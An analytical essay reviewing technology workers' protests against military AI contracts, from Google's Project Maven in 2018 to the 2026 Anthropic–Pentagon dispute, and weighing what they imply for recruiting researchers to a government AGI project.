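# Tech worker resistance to military AI work since Project Maven, and what it implies for staffing a government AGI project

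## The 2018 Google protest and the idea of a government AGI project

Since 2018, employees of American technology companies have protested against military uses of the software they build. They have written open letters, held sit-ins, resigned and tried to form unions. Their protests bear on whether leading researchers would work for government pay if the US government set up a classified project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

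Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes them as working with little government oversight. A government project would therefore have to draw most of its experts from those companies, or hire the companies themselves.

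### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays published in June 2024. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. This was more a forecast than a wish. His main reasons were that he doubted a private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its models, and he thought no chief executive should have sole control of a technology he compared to nuclear weapons.

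In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a core team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He did not expect the military to employ them directly, though he allowed that it might. He thought it more likely that the leading AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and that this venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Researchers in such a venture could stay on a company payroll, so government pay is an obstacle for only some versions of the project.

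Aschenbrenner thought researchers would join out of duty, because those who got the call would owe their service to the free world. He admitted that the site would lack the comforts of an overpaid researcher's life, but expected the same small circle of people to carry on there much as they do in San Francisco. He also reported that the idea of a government project surprised his friends in that city at first, but that most came to find it obvious. That is weak evidence about recruitment, since people can expect a project to happen and still decline to join it. In a footnote on another matter, he supposed that AI would by then have automated most of what the companies' employees do. If so, researchers would soon lose whatever bargaining power they have.

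The idea reached Congress five months later. The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve members of the commission, which Congress created in 2000, approved the report. The commissioners defined AGI more strictly than most, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They recommended that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of suppliers' queues. The emphasis on contracts implies that company staff would do much of the research, but neither step addresses recruitment.

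Some who favour a large national effort reject the comparison with the wartime bomb programme because it assumes secrecy. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) contrasted a classified, single-purpose project led by the military with the Apollo moon programme, which civilians ran in public view. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimated that each programme took about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, equivalent to some $100 billion today. They objected that secret, centralised development would feed public suspicion of AI. They were not writing about recruitment, but the two models would offer researchers very different jobs.

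Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, and noted that experts disagree about how likely it is. She considered how a president might do so using the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts, though the extent of that power is contested. The powers she describes apply to companies and their supplies, not individual employees. She also recommended giving the project's technical staff a channel for dissent on safety grounds, with a surrogate to speak for them so that they could stay anonymous.

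No government AGI project is publicly known to exist as of December 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. He found that the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the Defense Production Act had not been used for such a project, though he noted that some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or later. Since then the administration has kept to looser arrangements. In September the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October President Trump told *Time* that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic: "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Nationalization had still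 not happened at the end of that month, when Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department leads the Genesis Mission, the existing federal programme closest to a government AGI project, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, on subjects such as nuclear plant design and the electric grid. One call for proposals, worth $293 million, drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Scientists will evidently take federal money to apply AI to this kind of research,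 but that doesn't show they would move to a guarded site to build AGI.

A secret project could exist without leaving a public trace. Aschenbrenner points out in Situational Awareness that neither Congress nor the vice president knew of the Manhattan Project. But if a few hundred prominent researchers left their companies today, their colleagues would almost certainly notice.

### The protest against Project Maven

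There is no government AGI project to observe, so the evidence about staffing has to come from what technology workers did when their employers took military contracts. Later protesters look back to the case that began at Google in early 2018.

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that used machine learning to pick out and label objects and people in drone video so that human analysts could review it faster. Academics who opposed the project described some of its early stages in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons. Citing the news site Defense One, they wrote that special operations forces in the Middle East had run the first trials with footage from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. The Pentagon planned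 to extend the system to the larger Predator and Reaper drones, and eventually to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that can take in an entire town.

Google maintained that it provided only open-source software, Gizmodo reported, but the academics wrote that it was also supplying engineering expertise and assistance. On Google's account, the military could keep using the code without the company, so its departure would have little effect on the Pentagon. If the academics were right, however, Google's engineers were doing skilled work for the programme that they could withhold.

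Many employees learned of the contract only when word spread inside the company in late February 2018. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo at the time that the company was drafting "policies and safeguards" for its use of machine learning. Soon afterwards Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, spoke in favour of Maven at a staff meeting. Google defended the work as non-offensive. In an April statement, a spokesperson said that the technology flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives and spare analysts tedious work.

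Google employees who opposed Project Maven wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter, which the Software Ethics Casebook reproduces, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They demanded that Google cancel the project and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. This policy would have covered much more than drones, and it would have applied however the Pentagon used the software. The signers also rejected in advance the argument that responsibility lay with the customer, writing that a company could not outsource it to third parties.

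When the academics wrote their own letter, they counted more than 3,100 signatures on the Google employees' petition. Gizmodo reported that the total had reached nearly 4,000 by May, a small minority of Google's workforce but a large number for an internal petition about a single contract.

Google made its first concession in April. Greene told employees at a town hall that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, according to a Defense One account relayed in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018). She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without such guidelines. Some employees left unpersuaded and worried about JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract for which Google was a contender. A senior defence official had described Maven to Defense One as a "pathfinder"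 that could lead to more business. The same month, the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of workers from across the industry, started a petition asking Google, IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work.

One employee told Gizmodo that staff had expected news of the promised principles within a few weeks but had seen nothing by May. Greene and others held several sessions at which speakers argued for and against the project. In May, about a dozen employees resigned in protest. Gizmodo described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some later accounts give a larger number, such as the "dozens" in Kelleher's (2018) *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Gizmodo's reporters spoke to several of those leaving, so its lower figure is more reliable.

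Those who left wrote accounts of their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare and thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to someone's death. Others thought Google should stay out of military work and worried that its political decisions would erode users' trust. But much of what they told Gizmodo was about Google rather than the Pentagon. They said executives had become less open about contested decisions and less willing to listen. Several had grievances unrelated to Maven, including Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. One saw no reason to stay after realising that they could no longer honestly recommend Google to job seekers. All spoke anonymously, and Gizmodo's report gives no job titles, so it is unclear how many of the dozen, if any,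 were AI researchers whom Google would have struggled to replace.

In their letter, the academics backed the staff's demand that Google end the contract. They also asked Google to promise not to develop military technologies or let the military use Google's personal data, and to pledge to stay out of autonomous weapons and support a ban on them. They worried most about targeted killing, especially strikes on people whom analysts select by patterns of behaviour seen from the air. They predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review or drop it.

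ICRAC's letter had collected 1,179 signatures by 25 June. The first hundred signers included Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two pioneers of the neural networks on which current AI rests, and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. They also included many anthropologists, sociologists and scholars of communication, so the Software Ethics Casebook's description of the signers as AI researchers is too broad. Bengio's and Schmidhuber's signatures show that objections to military AI extended to the top of the field. However, professors did not give up a salary by signing, so the letter is weaker evidence than a resignation of what its signers were prepared to lose.

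### Google's decision and the AI Principles

On 1 June 2018, a Google executive reportedly told employees that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that Google kept working on the project until the contract expired in 2019, a detail that later accounts tend to omit. Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company decided only not to renew it, and the Pentagon continued Maven after Google left.

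Pichai published the AI Principles, Google's rules for its work on the technology, on 7 June. Seven were general aims such as safety, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias. He then listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
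- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with generally accepted standards of human rights and international law

Pichai said in the same post that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. Google ruled out weapons, but by keeping the military as a customer it turned down the broader of the employees' two demands, a promise never to build warfare technology.

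Kelleher thought the principles were vague because they did not make clear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose" or which international norms Google had in mind. Maven, for example, is hard to classify. Software that labels drone footage for an analyst is not a weapon, and Google had said all along that its purpose was to save lives. Whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the analyst's superiors do next. Castelino also doubted that the principles would keep Google out of similar programmes. They were only company policy, so Google could change them, and it revised them in February 2025.

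### Why the protest succeeded

The people involved left a partial record of Google's reasons. Greene's reported remarks in April show that the company had already tied any further contracts of this kind to a set of principles when the letter had little more than 3,000 signatures, a month before the resignations. Google's public statements treated the objections as legitimate, and the spokesperson called the conversations with employees "hugely important and beneficial". But the employees who resigned believed that executives had stopped listening. Gizmodo concluded in May that the pressure seemed to have done little to change Google's position, though within weeks Google had given up the renewal.

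The claim that the protest caused the decision comes from journalists and analysts who wrote about it. Kelleher says Google acted "under pressure". Castelino describes the decision as a response to internal protest and infers that Google's workforce can influence the company's priorities. The sequence of events fits the causal claim well, and the claim is very probably right, but the sequence doesn't show which pressure mattered. The letter, the resignations, the academics' objections and the bad press all came within about three months, and any of them could have made executives fear for the company's reputation or its ability to hire.

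Google could also give way without breaking its contract, which was due to end in 2019, by letting it lapse. It had taken a similar approach after buying the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, when, as Meyer recounts, it honoured the firm's existing military contracts and said it would seek no new ones. Its staff were used to arguing with management and sometimes winning, as they had in 2015, when they and outside users overturned a ban on sexually explicit material on its blogging service. Maven might have led to more Pentagon work, but Google's main business lay elsewhere. The managers of a government AGI project would have less room to compromise, because they could change its rules or leadership to keep their researchers but could not drop the work itself.

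## The view that a government project would find staff despite protest

The Pentagon continued Project Maven after Google left, and the programme is now far larger than the one Google's employees opposed. People who expect a government AGI project to find staff can treat this as their main precedent. They can argue that protest changes which company does the work, and sometimes which employees keep their jobs there, but doesn't stop the government from getting its software. They can also argue that employers have become much better at withstanding protest since 2018. The argument requires only that enough capable people take the job for whatever reason, so it doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's expectation that researchers would join out of duty.

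### Maven after Google

Google gave up little revenue when it let the Maven contract lapse. It had told employees that the project was worth "only" $9 million, although The Intercept (2019) reported that senior executives had seen the potential for $250 million.

The Pentagon also kept the software. According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards while another company maintained them. This bore out Google's claim that the military could use the code without its help. Apple bought the other company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. The programme therefore survived the loss of two suppliers in about a year.

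Larger firms took up similar work. Microsoft began analysing drone and other aerial footage for the military in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, under contracts that Data Center Dynamics puts at $30 million and $20 million respectively. Amazon did so even though the Tech Workers Coalition had petitioned it in 2018 to refuse Pentagon work. ECS Federal, a technology staffing company, held a Maven contract worth $142 million. According to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, the Pentagon later deleted the public records of that contract and others, worth about $200 million in all, citing national security exceptions in procurement law. Such secrecy makes protest harder, since Google's employees organised only after word of Maven spread inside the company.

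Palantir, a data-analysis company, gained the most. In 2018, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, began working with it and a few other organisations on a single platform for displaying drone video and the objects that AI had detected in it. Palantir's prototype won out and became the Maven Smart System. The Next Web (2019), relaying the first report of Palantir's role, noted that the company already supplied surveillance software to American immigration agencies. Palantir's engineers had chosen an employer known for such work, whereas many of Google's had not expected to help the military.

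Palantir's system does much more than the image-labelling software of 2018. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, AI models mark potential targets in live video with a yellow box. A user can select one, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using the system matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

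Maven's funding also grew. The Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all its services.) In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 funding for the Maven system and a companion platform.

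The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

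All this is strong evidence that the Pentagon can find engineers to build and run military AI when a well-known company walks away. It is harder to tell whether the protest delayed Maven. Nobody knows how fast the project would have grown with Google, and the large Palantir contract came six years after the employees' letter.

### The Microsoft headset

In November 2018, months after Google's decision, Microsoft won a US Army contract worth about $480 million to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a combat headset based on HoloLens, Microsoft's goggles that overlay digital images on the wearer's view. The Army wanted the headset to increase soldiers' "lethality" by helping them detect and engage an enemy first.

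In February 2019, Microsoft employees published an open letter to chief executive Satya Nadella and president Brad Smith. The employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, adopt a public policy ending its development of any weapons technology, and appoint an outside ethics board with power to enforce that policy. More than 50 people had signed when the letter appeared, and later counts reached the low hundreds, at a company with well over 100,000 employees.

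The signers objected partly over consent. Engineers had worked on HoloLens believing it would help architects and surgeons, then found they had contributed to a weapon. Smith had already offered to let employees who objected to military work move to other projects. The signers replied that this did not help people who did not know what their work was for.

Nadella responded within days, telling CNN that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to withhold technology from the institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom. Microsoft kept the contract and met none of the signers' three demands. In March 2021 the Army offered the company a $22 billion extension to produce the headsets, according to Cornillie's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*. Microsoft's defence contracts totalled about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2020, roughly 50 per cent more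 than two years earlier.

IVAS did run into serious trouble, but the problems were with hardware and comfort, and there is no sign that refusals by staff caused them. Soldiers who tested it in 2022 reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the whole sum if soldiers would not wear it. Congress then refused most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets. In February 2025 Microsoft agreed to hand development and production to Anduril, a weapons start-up, and stayed on as the cloud supplier. The protest, which involved a few hundred people at most, had not stopped Microsoft from doing the work.

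### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

Google let employees protest Project Maven, and those who left did so by choice. Six years later, it dismissed employees in a dispute over Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies had objected to the contract in an open letter that year, and the No Tech for Apartheid campaign grew around their demand that the companies withdraw. Google maintained that the contract did not cover highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

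On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, members of the campaign occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale, they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of the protesters. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more within a week, and the campaign put the total at about 50.

Google said that the protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues, and that it had confirmed that each employee it dismissed was involved. The campaign's members said that the sit-ins were peaceful and that some of those dismissed had not taken part. Dismissed workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, arguing that Google had punished them for protected collective action and asking for their jobs back.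 Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

Microsoft responded similarly that year. Hossam Nasr, an engineer on its Azure cloud service, helped start a group called No Azure for Apartheid after learning that the Israeli military used Azure. In late October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He told In These Times, for its article *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. The article is sympathetic to the protesters but acknowledges that they are a small fraction of the workforce. It also reports that many of those dismissed are still organising years later, so the dismissals have not ended the campaigns.

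### Why employees lost leverage

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In a company blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex. They said that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The pledge had been the most lasting result of the Maven protest, and Google withdrew it without cancelling a contract or consulting its staff.

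Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told a reporter with the same surname what had changed (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). She attributed the change partly to layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, which have made employees more cautious. Companies want to spend the money on AI, she said, and believe it may even replace engineers. She added that technology workers had never organised well because employers had treated them well enough that they felt little need to.

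The rest of her explanation is that Google learned from Maven to crack down on internal discussion. The 2018 petition depended on employees being able to find one another, which is harder now that Google has closed many of its internal mailing lists and shut down its internal social network.

Laura Nolan left Google in 2018, so she is a better witness to the protest than to the company's later conduct. But an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher interviewed for the same article supported much of what she said. The researcher said many colleagues were unaware of the classified contract Google signed in 2026 because management had never clearly told them about it. The open letter opposing the contract had about a thousand signatures, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2018. The researcher also thought that shrinking headcounts had made it harder to push back.

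A government project could restrict discussion far more tightly than Google can. Classification rules would stop employees from sharing information across teams or taking a complaint to a reporter, and a manager could revoke someone's access to the site. But layoffs put less pressure on the most sought-after AI researchers than on ordinary software engineers, because rival companies would hire those researchers at once.

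### War Force

The government has also begun to recruit engineers directly. At the end of June 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, launched a hiring campaign named War Force with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that oversees the federal workforce. In OPM's announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called it "a call to action for patriotic forward-deployed engineers". The recruits would work with military units on frontier AI, among other things, to produce "a more lethal United States military", so applicants would have known the purpose of the work.

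MeriTalk reported that the posts pay $125,776 to $197,200 a year and last two years, with a possible extension to four. Applicants must be US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon planned to hire hundreds of people in addition to the thousand or more that Tech Force, a government-wide scheme, was seeking, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*.

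Tech Force is the nearest guide to how many people want such jobs. About 25,000 people had expressed interest within weeks of its launch in December 2025 (Rozen, *Trump's AI hiring campaign draws interest from 25,000 hopefuls*). In July 2026, the Pentagon closed applications early for a separate cybersecurity apprenticeship after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Protest at the technology companies has not left the government short of people who want technical jobs, even at the Pentagon.

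Hiring them has gone more slowly. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that Tech Force can use a faster procedure than the standard federal one, which takes about 100 days. Yet it had brought in only about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). With so much interest, screening and paperwork are more likely than principled refusal to explain the shortfall.

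The government has also struggled to keep such people. The Defense Digital Service, an earlier Pentagon team of technologists, closed in 2025 after mass resignations, and the Internal Revenue Service had lost more than 2,000 technology workers by that June (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, 2025). These losses came amid the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, so they are stronger evidence about the government as an employer than about objections to military work.

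The bigger limit of this evidence is that it concerns recruits who will mostly install and adapt AI that companies have already built. Tech Force requires neither a degree nor any fixed amount of experience, and Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, describes the War Force recruits as young. An AGI project would need many such engineers, and it could probably get them. It would also need people who know how to train a model better than any that exists, and a large pool of applicants is weak evidence about whether those people would join.

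### When pressure still worked

Microsoft's dealings with Israel are also the best recent counterexample to the view that protest no longer matters. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered an outside review. Current and former employees set up an encampment on its campus and later that month occupied Brad Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed several of those involved. In September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off the unit's access to certain cloud storage and AI services.

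Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, and Microsoft's employees had protested for more than a year before it without a comparable result, so the disclosure probably mattered more than the sit-ins. Still, the staff campaign had made the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore, and the company made the concession while it was dismissing the people who had asked for it. The concession was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. A customer that can switch to another supplier loses time and convenience, much as the Pentagon did when Google left Maven.

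### Replacing a company and replacing a researcher

That kind of substitution is central to the optimistic case, but it works less well as the technology becomes more specialised. By 2026 the Maven system relied on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, for its language features. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic that year, Michael admitted that he could not easily switch to other models, because fitting one into classified systems took a lot of work. CSIS reports that the Pentagon has since reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to supply their models for classified networks. It could find substitutes only because several companies had independently built models of similar quality. A government project that had absorbed those companies would have no such rivals to replace it.

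Individual researchers are even harder to replace if few other people can do their work. Google could dismiss about 50 of its roughly 180,000 employees with little disruption. In a core team of a few hundred, the size Aschenbrenner imagined, 50 people would be a large share of the staff, and some of them might be the only ones who understood a part of the system.

The methods companies have used since 2018 also affect only their own employees. Google could dismiss the protesters in Kurian's office and close the mailing lists on which others might have organised. Neither step would persuade a researcher at a private laboratory to accept a government offer, which the researcher can decline without protesting publicly.

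Supporters of the optimistic view can fairly reply that much of the anger at Google and Microsoft came from people who found out late that their work had a military use, as the HoloLens engineers and Nasr did. A government AGI project would have fewer people to recruit from, but its recruits would know from the start whom they were working for, so they would be less likely to rebel than Google's staff were in 2018.

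## The view that losing leading researchers would cripple a project

Researchers who know what a government project is for can also refuse to join it. Some people think such refusals would cripple the project because too few other researchers could train a leading model. If they are right, a few dozen refusals among the best candidates could do more damage than the thousands of signatures on Google's 2018 petition.

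The most direct statement of the scarcity argument concerns Google DeepMind's London office. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two current employees and a former one, all supporters of a union there. All three thought the researchers had unusual leverage because Google could not easily replace them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about people leaving that it has made no layoffs in years, and that the models may change before new employees have learned to work on them. The former employee, Sofia Liguori, told her that the companies behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain those models.

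These claims are about leverage over a company, and the people making them hope to use that leverage. Neither Steinhorn nor her interviewees discuss a government AGI project, so applying their argument to one requires assuming that the project would need the same people and that their objections to their employers' contracts would also keep them out of the project. The second assumption is plausible because the disputes of 2026 were largely about who decides how the military uses a model. Some researchers want the developer to keep a veto over those uses, and a government-owned project would not offer that.

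### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such terms give the company no veto over the government's lawful uses of its model. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of court findings in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

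Amodei did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company defended its two limits by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Anthropic was asking for much less than Google's petitioners in 2018, who had wanted their company out of war altogether.

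Hegseth responded on 3 March by designating Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) assured customers that the label covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Even so, Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

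Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the resulting designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

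On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs and hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, but no decision had been reported by early December.

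The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of that work had moved, Constantin reports. Anthropic, a leading company, had refused the department at great harm to itself, and the department replaced most of what it supplied in about six months. This counts against the idea that one laboratory could hold up the military by withholding its model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of losing researchers, because the department was switching between finished products rather than building one.

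### The joint letter and OpenAI's contract

As Hegseth's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. According to The Decoder, the first signers included nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total soon passed 450, including almost 400 from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Reports of the later total range from nearly 900, in Fortune (2026) on 10 March, to "almost a thousand", in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI is a far smaller company than Google, so its smaller number of signers does not mean that its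 employees cared less.

In this letter, unlike earlier petitions, employees of two competitors defended a third. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted at the time that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies. If both had held out, the Pentagon would have had fewer alternative suppliers, which is how the signers hoped to overcome the problem of substitution. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

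Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among those who signed the brief. More than 100 of Google's AI employees had written to him asking for the same limits on Gemini. His signature is good evidence that the concern reached the most senior technical staff, though backing another company's lawsuit is a much weaker form of resistance than refusing to work.

OpenAI was the first to break with Anthropic. It had publicly supported the company's red lines, but after Anthropic's talks collapsed, it signed a contract that allowed "all lawful use" of its models. Some employees protested and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan.

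By May the contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, according to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, though he warned that unpublished clauses might undermine the guarantee. The backlash therefore probably won a real change in the terms, at a company whose staff were especially valuable to it. But OpenAI was losing customers as well as goodwill among its employees, and it kept the contract.

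### Google's contract

In late April, more than 600 Google employees, including directors and vice presidents, wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to reject a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. Google signed the deal hours after they made the demand public, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It also includes a statement that Google does not intend the technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and that it "should not be used for" either. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. But Bullock said Google would have to remove any safeguard built into Gemini that prevented the government from doing something lawful. He saw no equivalent clause in the published part of OpenAI's contract.

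The limit to lawful uses also allows what legal experts say can amount to mass surveillance, because current American law lets agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone. He was more worried that the contract would set a precedent for later, more capable systems. An AGI would be such a system, and a government that owned it would not need a supplier's permission to change its safeguards.

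Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue. A spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In 2018 the Pentagon would probably have done no more to a reluctant supplier than take its business elsewhere. By April 2026, as Anthropic's experience had shown, a refusal could bring a ban and a long lawsuit, which gave Google's executives a strong reason to go against their employees' wishes.

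### The researchers who resigned

*Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a July 2026 essay by the research scientist Alex Turner, describes his efforts to stop the deal from inside the company. Turner first campaigned against Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed at least two people in January. When the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, he turned his attention to military contracts. He organised a petition to Dean that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, and wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms for Google to use instead of the Pentagon's terms.

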